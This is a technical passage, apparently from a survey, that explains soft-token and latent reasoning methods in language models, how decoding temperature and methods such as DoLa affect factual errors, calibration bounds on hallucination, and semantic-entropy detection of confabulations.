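The token is therefore the only route from the upper layers back to the lowest one. With the cache alone, a chain of dependent steps could span at most 64 layers, however long the text. Each token the model writes lets the chain continue through up to 64 more.

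The sampled token alone is often enough. If the model gives "7" a probability of 99.9%, feeding back the whole distribution would add almost nothing. It would add more when "7" has 60% and "9" has 40%, because if "7" is sampled, the lowest layers at the next step receive no sign that "9" was also likely.

### Averaging the input vectors

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, replace the sampled token with a weighted average. Each token v has an input vector e(v), also called its embedding, and the next input is

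e(next) = Σ p(v) e(v), where the sum runs over all tokens v.

Researchers call such an input a soft token. If the toy model of the tea drinker used the rows of its output matrix as input vectors, the average would be (0.70, 0.09), while the vector for "tea" alone would be (1, 0).

In exact arithmetic, this average would preserve all the information in the toy model's hidden state. Moving h in any direction shifts probability towards tokens whose vectors point that way, which moves the average too, so different hidden states always give different averages. This isn't guaranteed in larger models. Zhang and colleagues note that models above 7 billion parameters typically use separate input and output matrices, and their method also removes unlikely tokens before averaging.

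Their argument for the method starts from the exact probability of an answer y to a prompt x, which sums over every possible reasoning token t:

p(y | x) = Σ p(t | x) p(y | x, t) ≈ p(y | x, average of t).

The approximation replaces many runs with one run on an averaged input. It is exact if the network responds linearly to its input, but neural networks generally don't. If one plan begins with "add" and another with "multiply", an input halfway between the two words might not produce a mixture of the two plans.

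The method uses soft tokens only for reasoning, and the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens. Soft tokens are unlike anything in the training data, so long stretches of them can make the model repeat itself. A rule called Cold Stop therefore ends the reasoning once entropy has stayed low for a set number of steps.

QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, averaged 83.84% on four tests of mathematics and science with ordinary sampling, 84.68% with greedy decoding and 86.32% with Soft Thinking. Its correct solutions were 11.6% shorter with Soft Thinking than with ordinary sampling. Nearly two thirds of the 2.48-point gain over sampling comes from a competition with only 30 problems, of which Soft Thinking solved 25 and greedy decoding solved 24.

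### Blending in the sampled token

Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, keep the draw and mix the sampled token with the distribution. In their method, Mixture of Inputs, the weight of token v in the next input is

w(v) = [H p(v) + (β + 1 − H) y(v)] / (β + 1).

Here y(v) is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for every other token, H is the entropy divided by its maximum, and β is a setting. The blend usually stays close to the sampled token. Even if 12 tokens out of 131,072 split the probability equally, H is only 0.21, and with β = 1 the sampled token gets 90% of the weight.

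Mixture of Inputs raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 points across four models and four tests. QwQ-32B rose from 72.86% to 74.15%. On two of the tests, the researchers reported results from the best setting for each method, which favoured Mixture of Inputs. They tried six values of β with every combination of temperature and top-p, so they tested six times as many settings for it as for ordinary sampling. On the other two tests, which used fixed settings, QwQ-32B gained 2.02 and 0.19 points.

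Zhuang and colleagues also tried Soft Thinking's formula, the plain weighted average, and QwQ-32B's average score fell to 60.96%. Its score on programming problems fell from 76.32% to 53.42%. Part of the disagreement with Soft Thinking may come from Cold Stop, since they describe no such rule for their version.

An independent rerun of Soft Thinking reproduced the reduction in length but not the gain in accuracy. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) ran the method on QwQ-32B. Its best score on 500 mathematics problems was 96.84%, compared with 97.08% for ordinary decoding. On the 30-problem competition it scored 76.25%, compared with 77.29%. With Cold Stop, the soft runs were 6% to 12% shorter.

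### Feeding back the hidden state

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) presents Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought. This method bypasses the output layer and uses the final hidden state h as the next input vector, so everything in h reaches the lowest layer.

An ordinary model can't use hidden states as input without retraining, as Zhuang and colleagues found when they tried it. Coconut therefore trains the model in stages. The first stage uses fully written reasoning, the next replaces the first written step with a hidden-state step, and later stages replace more, until the model writes only its answer. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a related method, CODI, which trains the hidden-state steps to match the hidden states of a model that reasons in words.

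Hao and colleagues report that Coconut beat written reasoning on logic problems that require a lot of search. They argue that one hidden state can hold several possible next steps, so the model can evaluate them in parallel instead of choosing one. Other researchers call this superposition.

Some theory supports the idea. According to *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025), an earlier proof showed that a two-layer model with continuous steps can decide whether a route connects two points in a network of n points. It can do so in a number of steps proportional to n, compared with n² for written tokens. The same paper remarks that Coconut's benefits seem confined to a test designed for it.

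### What a network does with a mixed input

A soft token can support parallel reasoning only if the network carries the alternatives forward. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested this by comparing soft and ordinary reasoning in QwQ-32B on the 500 mathematics problems. They used the logit lens, which applies the output layer to hidden states from earlier layers to show which tokens those states make most likely. If the model were following several candidates at once, soft reasoning should have produced higher entropy in the middle layers, but the two entropy profiles were nearly identical.

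The two kinds of run could have contained different reasoning, so the researchers next changed one input at a time. Every 50 steps in a soft run, they computed the step twice, first with the soft token and then with the input vector of its most probable token, keeping the earlier soft tokens in the cache. The two sets of hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. For a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, the average was 0.998.

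These averages are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the soft tokens put nearly all their weight on one token. Their weights had an average entropy of 0.18 nats (0.26 bits), about the same as a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 95.5% and 4.5%. Replacing such an input with its top token changes little, however the network handles mixtures. A similarity of 0.996 also leaves some room for a real effect, since two vectors of equal length with that similarity can differ by 9% of their length.

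A stricter test gave the top 3, 10 or 15 tokens equal weight. The middle layers again produced nearly the same hidden states as for the top token alone. The input no longer showed which token was most probable, so the network must have recovered that information from the earlier text, presumably through the cache. With three equally weighted tokens, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell to 93.97%, and replies were about a quarter longer than with ordinary decoding.

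Many of the mixtures would have been useless for exploring solutions anyway. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that the candidate tokens at high-entropy steps were often prepositions or punctuation, such as two kinds of bracket. Mixing two brackets doesn't help a model compare two ways of solving a problem.

*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) also found, across various models, that the next prediction depends mainly on the most probable token in a soft input. Plain Soft Thinking therefore behaves much like greedy decoding, which is consistent with the competition results, where it solved one more problem than greedy decoding.

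### Coconut models without their hidden-state steps

The models in these tests had never trained on mixed inputs, so Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also took four small pretrained models and trained them with Coconut. In the task, ProsQA, the model is given a list of facts such as "Every dax is a wug" and must follow a chain of three to six of them to work out which of two made-up categories something belongs to.

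After training, the researchers removed the hidden-state steps and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two answers. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Written reasoning | Coconut | Coconut, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 85.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2, 135 million | 72.7 | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 85.0 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
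| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The largest loss was one point, or three questions out of 300. The logit lens suggests why. In the GPT-2 model that reasoned in words, the next link in the chain dominated the early steps, and the answer dominated only at the end. In the Coconut version, the answer dominated from the first step, so the model had apparently learned to find it in a single pass.

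With GPT-2, Coconut still scored 13.7 points higher than written reasoning. The hidden-state steps can't explain this gain if the model does equally well without them. The staged training is a more likely cause, because it teaches the model to answer with fewer and fewer written steps. The hidden-state steps may still help on a few questions. In one check, the model answered 17 of 500 test questions correctly only when it used them.

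Models trained from random weights behaved differently. On a simplified version of the task with only 40 tokens, a two-layer model scored 94.5% with its hidden-state steps and 13.8% without them in one run, and averaged 96.0% and 30.9% over three runs. At intermediate steps, the hidden states gave the most probability to the correct next link but left a substantial share for other links. This is the best evidence in the paper that a network can learn to hold several candidates at once.

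The size of the fall is harder to interpret. These models had learned to name the first item in the chain after one hidden-state step, the second after two, and so on. With the steps removed, a model may have answered about the start of the chain instead of the end, which could explain why it scored far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

### Putting randomness back

Given the same prompt, plain Soft Thinking produces the same reasoning every time, apart from rounding differences. This makes it unsuitable for reinforcement learning, which needs varied attempts so that it can reinforce the successful ones. Researchers have since added noise in several ways.

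*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* does so by adding Gumbel noise ε(v) to each token's log-probability before computing the weights:

y(v) = exp([ln p(v) + ε(v)]/τ) / Σ exp([ln p(u) + ε(u)]/τ).

As τ approaches zero, the token with the largest total gets all the weight, and the method becomes the Gumbel-max trick, an ordinary random draw. If two tokens are equally likely, one of them gets more than 90% of the weight in half of all cases at τ = 0.5, and in 89% of cases at τ = 0.1. Adding noise therefore makes the input more like a single sampled token.

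The paper reports that this version beat earlier methods on eight reasoning tests, but two later comparisons disagree on how well it works. Both used the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model without further training. On the four mathematics tests that both included, *Multiplex Thinking* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 4.5 points over ordinary reasoning, while *SofT-GRPO* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average loss of 0.15 points.

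The length limit probably explains much of the difference. Tang and colleagues cut replies off at 4,096 tokens, and the model solved 15.7% of the 2024 competition problems with ordinary reasoning. Zheng and colleagues measured 55.7% with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Under a tight limit, a method that shortens the reasoning can score higher simply because more replies reach an answer before the cutoff.

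### Reinforcement learning with soft tokens

Butt and colleagues trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with random noise added to each input vector. The "soft" version added noise to the weighted average, while the "fuzzy" version added it to the single most probable token and so passed back almost none of the distribution. The results below are for Llama 3.2 3B on 500 competition problems, after training on similar ones. All four versions reasoned in ordinary tokens during the test.

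| Training | Correct with greedy decoding (%) | At least one correct in 32 samples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 82.0 |
| Ordinary tokens | 49.1 | 78.7 |
| Fuzzy tokens | 48.5 | 81.5 |
| Soft tokens | 44.5 | 82.2 |

Ordinary training made single answers more accurate but the samples less varied, so fewer problems had at least one correct solution among 32 samples. Soft training avoided this loss but barely raised the share of such problems above the untrained model's 82.0%. Fuzzy training did nearly as well, so the noise probably accounts for most of the effect. Across all experiments, single-answer accuracy was broadly similar for the three kinds of training, and ordinary tokens generally worked best at test time, even for models trained on soft ones.

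Multiplex Thinking instead draws K tokens independently at each step and averages their input vectors to form the next input. If the top token has a probability of 95%, three draws all pick it 86% of the time, and the next input is then just that token's vector. The probability of drawing a given sequence of K tokens is the product of their individual probabilities, which reinforcement learning can raise or lower.

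This raised average accuracy on six tests over ordinary reinforcement learning, by 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.9 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With 1,024 samples per problem, the larger model solved about 55% of the 2025 competition problems at least once, compared with about 40% after ordinary training. These are the largest gains for any of the trained methods, but they come from the same experiments with the 4,096-token limit.

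SofT-GRPO uses the Gumbel method with τ = 0.1 during both training and testing. Averaged over three models and five mathematics tests, it beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 0.13 points when scored on single answers and by 2.19 points when scored on whether at least one of 32 samples was correct. Training collapsed when Zheng and colleagues raised τ to 0.25. They suspect that the softer inputs were too far from the input vectors the model was trained on, so the method seems to need inputs that are close to single tokens.

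Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026), in *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, go further and drop the output layer during reasoning. A smaller trained layer turns the hidden state into weights over 12,288 learned vectors, which need not correspond to words. They compared their results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with those from SofT-GRPO:

| Method | Average for one sample (%) | At least one correct in 32 samples (%) |
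|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary tokens | 58.09 | 83.23 |
| Untrained, soft tokens with noise | 56.28 | 82.41 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 61.28 | 82.39 |
| SofT-GRPO | 61.39 | 85.18 |
| Koriagin and colleagues | 57.32 | 86.22 |

When each method gets 32 attempts, the one without an output layer finds a correct solution most often, but a single attempt is slightly less accurate than one from the untrained model. Greater variety among the attempts helps if a program can check each answer, as in many programming tasks, but it is less useful to someone who asks once and can't check the reply.

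### How much training on single tokens explains

For current models, feeding back only the sampled token seems to reduce accuracy very little. In the favourable tests on QwQ-32B, feeding back more information raised accuracy by about 1 to 2.5 points, but in the independent rerun it lowered accuracy slightly. However, all the large models in these tests had first learned to read and write single tokens, so they may be unable to use the extra information.

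Rizvi-Martel and colleagues favour this explanation. They fed Pythia-1B equal mixtures of randomly chosen tokens. Entropy fell sharply in the last layers of the trained model but stayed high in a copy with random weights. Across versions saved during training, the final entropy fell gradually. They argue that next-token training rewards a network for settling on one token.

In the comparison with random weights, the untrained network's high entropy doesn't show that it kept the alternatives apart, because such a network tends to give a nearly uniform distribution for any input. A trained network's confident prediction in the last layer also doesn't show that it has lost the alternatives, since it could hold them in a form that the logit lens doesn't detect.

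Some of the paper's results suggest that other factors matter too. A small model trained first on written reasoning and then with Coconut still held several candidates in its hidden states. Depth also made a difference. Removing the hidden-state steps lowered the scores of two-layer models by 65 points on average, but those of eight-layer models by only 15 and twelve-layer models by 17, although the twelve-layer results varied widely between runs. A deeper network can follow more of the chain in one pass, so it has less need for extra steps. GPT-2 has twelve layers, so its shortcut may be partly due to its depth.

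Width also matters. Of two models with about 15 million parameters each, the one with two layers and 768 hidden dimensions scored 96.0%, and the one with twelve layers and 320 hidden dimensions scored 72.4%. No model with 64 or fewer hidden dimensions scored above 68.3%, and the hidden-state steps made almost no difference to those models' scores. Each problem involved about 28 items, and a narrow hidden state may not have room to keep many of them distinct.

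A fairer test would use a large model trained to reason with soft inputs from the beginning, but this training requires a lot of computation. Ordinary training can process every position in a text at once because the next token is already known. In Coconut, each step needs the hidden state from the previous one, so the steps must run in order, and training must trace errors back through all of them. According to Butt and colleagues, this computational burden limited Coconut to six hidden-state steps, while QwQ-32B uses more than 10,000 tokens on a typical competition problem.

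## How decoding settings change the rate of factual errors

Surveys of hallucination give opposite advice about temperature. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) lists low-temperature sampling, greedy decoding and beam search among the causes, because these methods favor the most probable token even when it is wrong. In its example, a model writing a biography calls a historical lawyer a "doctor" and then builds a false life story on that error. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) recommends lowering the temperature, because the model then picks fewer improbable tokens that could lead to errors.

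Either can be right about a particular question, because the effect of temperature depends on where the correct answer ranks.

### Two questions at five temperatures

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 0.3 and one wrong answer 0.4. Another 30 wrong answers have a probability of 0.01 each. Greedy decoding always gives the wrong answer, while sampling at temperature 1 is right 30% of the time. If a second question has the same probabilities but the right answer has 0.4 and its main rival 0.3, greedy decoding is always right and sampling is right only 40% of the time. These are the percentages of correct answers at each temperature:

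| Temperature | Right answer ranks second | Right answer ranks first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 19 | 81 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 63 | 49 |
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 35 |
| 2 | 13 | 15 | 14 |

On the first question, accuracy is highest at a moderate temperature. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises accuracy because it suppresses the 30 unlikely answers, but lowering it further shifts probability to the leading wrong answer.

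For a whole set of questions, this gives a simple rule:

greedy accuracy = share of questions whose most probable answer is right

sampling accuracy at temperature 1 = average probability of the right answer

If a model is calibrated, greedy decoding should be at least as accurate as sampling. Suppose the model's possible answers have the same probabilities, p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on in descending order, for each question in a large group. Calibration means that the top answer is right on a share p₁ of the questions, the second on a share p₂, and so on. Greedy accuracy is then p₁, and sampling accuracy is p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …, which can't exceed p₁ because the probabilities add up to 1. If the top answer has a probability of 40% and four others have 15% each, greedy decoding is right 40% of the time and sampling 25%. Sampling can do better only on questions where the top answer is wrong more often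 than its probability implies.

The rule for greedy decoding assumes that each answer is a single token. With longer answers, greedy decoding may not return the most probable one, as the Canberra example shows. An early token can also commit the model to a mistake. The rule for sampling still holds if we add up the probabilities of all the texts that give the right answer.

### What temperature sweeps have measured

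Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, tested two models at three temperatures. They gave each model the introduction to a Wikipedia article and asked questions about it, 1,200 in all. They also made versions of the articles with invented names, numbers and dates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs at the temperatures above 0:

| Model and type of article | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
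|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, real | 69.67 | 69.42 | 68.81 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, invented | 66.48 | 66.02 | 65.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, real | 91.67 | 91.61 | 91.00 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, invented | 88.78 | 88.69 | 88.06 |

Accuracy fell in every row as temperature rose, but never by more than 1.2 points. The 95% interval for OLMo's first score runs from 67.42% to 71.92%, so the fall could be due to chance. By the rule above, such a small difference suggests that the models usually put nearly all their probability on one answer, whether right or wrong. However, every question came with the relevant text, so this tested reading rather than memory.

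Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested memory in *Blind Men and the Elephant* with 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. A reply counted as complete only if it gave every documented version and no wrong answer. They ran four models at temperatures 0 and 1, and each model's share of complete replies differed by at most 0.46 percentage points between the two, which was not statistically significant. The choice of model mattered far more, with shares ranging from 1.4% to 52.4% across all 32 models in the study.

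Temperature can matter more when a model is unsure. In the *Inside-Out* experiment on hidden knowledge, which used three small models, greedy decoding was about 8 percentage points more accurate than one random sample. The models must often have ranked the right answer first while giving other answers a large share of the probability.

Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, report much larger losses. They asked five models general-knowledge questions at temperatures from 0.2 to 2, sampling ten answers per question and limiting each to five tokens. Every model's accuracy fell as temperature rose, in some cases by more than 60% for the smaller Llama models. They say this contradicts a 2024 study by Renze and Guven, which found that temperature had no significant effect on problem solving.

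But Fastowski and colleagues kept only questions that each model had answered correctly at temperature 0, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. If they had begun with the two toy questions, they would have kept only the second, and accuracy would have appeared to drop from 100% to 40% at temperature 1. Accuracy over both questions drops from 50% to 35%. This method suits their purpose of measuring how firmly a model holds a fact it can already state, but it can't show which temperature gives the fewest errors overall.

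### Long documents and long replies

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) reports the largest of these sweeps, which covered 35 open models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs per setting. A program generated the documents from a database, so the correct answers were known in advance. Some questions were about people or things that didn't appear in the documents, and any specific answer to those counted as a fabrication.

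Roig, who works for the AI vendor Kamiwaza, compared 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of them, but a higher temperature gave the fewest fabrications in 48. He concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models. However, the 48 combines the results of three higher temperatures. If temperature had no effect, each of the four settings would have the fewest fabrications in about 22 or 23 combinations. Temperature 0 had the fewest in 42, so it was a better choice than a typical higher setting.

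Many of the wins may also be noise. At temperature 0, one Qwen model fabricated answers to 24.01% of the trap questions on one server and 21.63% on another with the same hardware. With the shortest documents, overall accuracy typically differed by only about 2 points between the best and worst temperatures.

The evidence that temperature affects endless replies is stronger. With documents of 128,000 tokens or more, nearly every model that had this problem ran on to the length limit most often at temperature 0 and least often at temperature 1. In the most extreme case, this happened 48 times as often at temperature 0 as at temperature 1. Low temperature can therefore ruin a reply through repetition even when it doesn't increase factual errors.

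Evidence on long replies is scarce. *Grounded Optimization* (2026) had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, rewrite personal documents, and counted an average of 2.48 errors per document at temperature 0, 1.72 at 0.7 and 1.80 at 1. Judging by the counts, each setting had only 25 documents. Errors per document varied so widely that the standard error of the average at temperature 0 is about 0.8, which is larger than the 0.68 difference between temperatures 0 and 1. The paper warns against reading much into the trend. Each temperature produced at most one outright fabrication.

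Some weaker models are more sensitive to temperature. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved most models' average similarity to the reference answers by 0.01 to 0.02, but Falcon-7B's fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one set of questions. Similarity is only a rough measure of accuracy, because a false answer can share most of its words with a true one.

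### Why accuracy collapses above temperature 1

Temperatures well above 1 can cause factual errors even when the model gives the right token a high probability. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.9 and 100,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.1 equally, so each has a probability of one in a million. At temperature 2, each token's weight is the square root of its original probability. The right token has a weight of about 0.95, but the others have 0.001 each, or 100 in total. The model therefore samples the right token less than 1% of the time.

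Real distributions aren't this flat outside the top token, so the fall is usually less extreme. Truncation can prevent much of it, depending on the truncation settings. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowered its win rate by 34 points with top-p but by less than 4 with Top-H. These win rates measure the general quality of replies, not their accuracy. At temperature 2, a wrong answer may be gibberish, which a reader can spot more easily than a plausible false date.

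### Less randomness towards the end of a sentence

In 2022, researchers led by Nvidia tried to reduce factual errors by varying the amount of randomness within each sentence. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues argued that the start of a sentence can hardly be false, because it hasn't asserted anything yet. Later words have to agree with it, so a random choice there is riskier. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore lowers the top-p threshold with each token:

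p(t) = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1)),

where t is the token's position in the sentence, λ is the rate of decay and ω is a minimum. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the threshold is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.3 from the twelfth onwards. At 0.3, the method simply takes the top token whenever it has a probability of at least 0.3. The threshold returns to 0.9 when a new sentence begins.

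"Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation" measured errors as the share of names, dates and similar items in the generated text that didn't appear in a reference document. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the share was about 52% with ordinary top-p, 40% with greedy decoding and 42% with factual-nucleus sampling. Factual-nucleus sampling also produced more varied and less repetitive text than greedy decoding. The measure counts true details as errors if the reference document doesn't mention them.

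A word's position in a sentence only roughly predicts whether it states a fact. A sentence that begins "In 1879, Albert Einstein was born in" gives a date while the threshold is still near its highest. These results also come from base models that made many errors. Factual-nucleus sampling falls between greedy decoding and ordinary sampling, so it can improve accuracy only slightly for a model that is about equally accurate with either method, as in the MemoReason and ElephantBench tests.

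### Comparing the last layer with an earlier one

DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, can change which token ranks first, so it could correct some errors that greedy decoding always makes. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) based it on the idea that later layers add factual knowledge to a prediction that earlier layers have mostly shaped by common word patterns. At each step, the method applies the output layer to an earlier layer's hidden state as well as the final one. It chooses the earlier layer whose distribution differs most from the final one, and then scores each token v by

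log p_final(v) − log p_early(v).

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Washington State. At an early layer, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.40 and "Olympia" 0.05. At the final layer, they have 0.45 and 0.35. Greedy decoding would choose "Seattle", but DoLa chooses "Olympia" because its probability grew sevenfold between the layers, while that of "Seattle" grew only 1.1-fold. A token whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million would have grown a thousandfold, so DoLa excludes tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability.

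DoLa raised the scores of the original LLaMA models by 12 to 17 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Gains on other tests were mostly a few points. TruthfulQA may suit the method especially well, because a popular misconception is likely to be strong in the early layers. If a wrong answer emerges in the later layers instead, DoLa will favour it.

In a later paper, *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues trained Llama 2 to produce replies with more correct claims. On new topics, the trained model made more accurate statements than the same model did with decoding methods designed for factuality, including DoLa.

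### A lower bound for calibrated models

Decoding settings can't fix an error if the model has no way to determine the truth. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a calibrated model must make false statements at a certain rate, even if its training data contain no errors.

Suppose the training data consist of a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of those statements give a fact that appears only once. If we removed one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that the fact in it was missing from the rest. A new statement should therefore have about a 20% chance of giving a fact that the data don't contain. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

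A calibrated model should give unseen statements about the same total probability, 20%. But for each unseen birthday, there is one true date and 364 false ones, and nothing in the data distinguishes them. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the dates, about 19.9% of its statements will be false. In general,

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms.

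The small terms shrink as the training data grow and as plausible falsehoods outnumber true facts by a wider margin. Miscalibration here measures how far the total probability the model assigns to a group of statements differs from their real frequency, where each group contains statements to which the model assigns similar probabilities. If miscalibration were 5 percentage points in the example, the bound would fall to about 15%.

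The theorem assumes that each text states at most one fact and that the facts are arbitrary, so no pattern reveals the missing ones. It also applies to texts sampled from the model's own distribution. Greedy decoding and truncation change that distribution and make it miscalibrated, so the bound need not apply to their output. For example, a program that always printed the same true sentence would never hallucinate, though it would be useless. But if someone asks for a particular birthday that wasn't in the training data, greedy decoding still outputs a date, which will be right about one time in 365.

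Kalai and Vempala point out that the bound does not explain why models invent books or make arithmetic mistakes, because books appear many times in the data and arithmetic follows rules. Those errors need another explanation, such as a weak model or poor training.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this relationship by training simple word-sequence models and small transformers on data in which they controlled the share of facts that appeared only once. Hallucination rose with that share, as the theorem suggests. They also deliberately made the models less calibrated by repeating training examples. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples reduced hallucination by up to 40%. These results support the theory in a controlled setting but don't show what share of a commercial model's errors it explains.

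### Why tests reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, extends the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". It links generating true statements to the easier task of recognising them. Imagine a test set in which half the statements are true and half are random plausible errors, and classify each one as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The paper proves that

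rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × classification error − miscalibration − a small term.

If the classification is wrong 10% of the time, a well-calibrated model must generate errors at least about 20% of the time. This result covers mistakes from any cause, including the model being too weak to learn a pattern. For arbitrary facts, the paper derives a version of the earlier bound. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

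A model could avoid the bound by always answering "I don't know", but it would then be miscalibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining discourages miscalibration. If a model gave some group of statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling that group's probabilities would lower the training loss, so a well-trained base model should have little miscalibration of this kind.

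Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that answers with confidence c then has an expected score of c − 3(1 − c), or 4c − 3, which is positive only if c is above 0.75.

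OpenAI's blog post about the paper gives results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy but made nearly three times as many errors, which shows why accuracy is a poor measure of reliability. The comparison doesn't show that scoring caused the difference, because the two models differ in many other ways.

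The proposal depends on models being well calibrated, but Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-training often damages calibration. The paper also has no experiment showing that changing the scoring makes a trained model hallucinate less. Its account of incentives is plausible, but developers could also reward abstention during training without waiting for public tests to change.

### Errors that no decoder can remove

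A decoder that uses only the next-token probabilities can't distinguish two questions with the same probabilities. In the two toy questions, the right answer ranks first in one and second in the other. If the decoder picks the first-ranked answer with probability a and the second-ranked answer with probability b, its average accuracy is (a + b)/2, which can't exceed 50%. Greedy decoding reaches that limit, so no choice of temperature or truncation can beat it on this pair.

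DoLa may do better because it also uses earlier hidden states, which could separate the two questions if the network has stored the facts. But it can't recover a birthday that was never in the training data. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) similarly argues that adjusting temperature can make replies more repeatable but can't correct missing, outdated or false associations in the model.

Arbitrary errors change from one sample to the next, which shows that the model is uncertain. A consistent error recurs in nearly every sample, without this sign of uncertainty. If a model gives an outdated answer a probability of 99% and the current one 0.1%, greedy decoding always returns the outdated answer, and sampling returns the current one about once in a thousand attempts. Refusing to answer when the top probability is low would prevent many arbitrary errors, but it would not prevent this one.

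Outside information, such as a recent document that a program finds and adds to the prompt, can correct a consistent error. The model must still abstain when the document doesn't contain the answer. Roig tested models with 32,000 tokens of documents. At each model's best temperature, the best model invented answers to 1.19% of questions about things that weren't in the documents, and the median model to about 25%. With 200,000 tokens, none of the 11 models tested got below 10% at any temperature.

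## Detecting invented answers by sampling repeatedly

Asking a model the same question several times can expose a wrong answer if that answer changes from one sample to the next, even when nobody has the right answer to compare it with. Semantic entropy is the best-known method that works this way. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested it on a wide range of questions in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), which builds on a 2023 paper by three of the same researchers. The method works well for arbitrary errors but fails when the model gives the same wrong answer consistently.

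### From ten answers to one number

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. Given the same prompt, a model sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. They call such errors confabulations, meaning claims that are wrong and arbitrary.

To detect them, a program first samples ten answers at temperature 1. A language model then sorts the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither can be true unless the other is. The sorting model also sees the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as equivalent. Finally, the program computes the entropy over the groups:

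SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the share of group c.

Suppose ten samples fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2. The entropy is then −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats (1.49 bits). If the samples are instead ten rewordings of one answer, they form a single group with a share of 1, and the entropy is zero. Entropy over the exact texts would treat the rewordings as ten different outcomes and give ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the highest possible value for ten samples. Semantic entropy therefore estimates the entropy of the answer distribution, without the uncertainty about wording.

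The full version weights each group by the token probabilities of its texts. A simpler version, used in the example, only counts the texts in each group, so it also works with services that don't return probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well.

### The original tests

The main experiment used trivia, general knowledge and biology questions, real Google searches, and school mathematics problems. Six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered each question in one sentence. The researchers withheld the passages that came with some of the questions, because the models would otherwise have made too few errors to study. They checked whether semantic entropy predicted mistakes in a separate answer, sampled at a temperature of 0.1.

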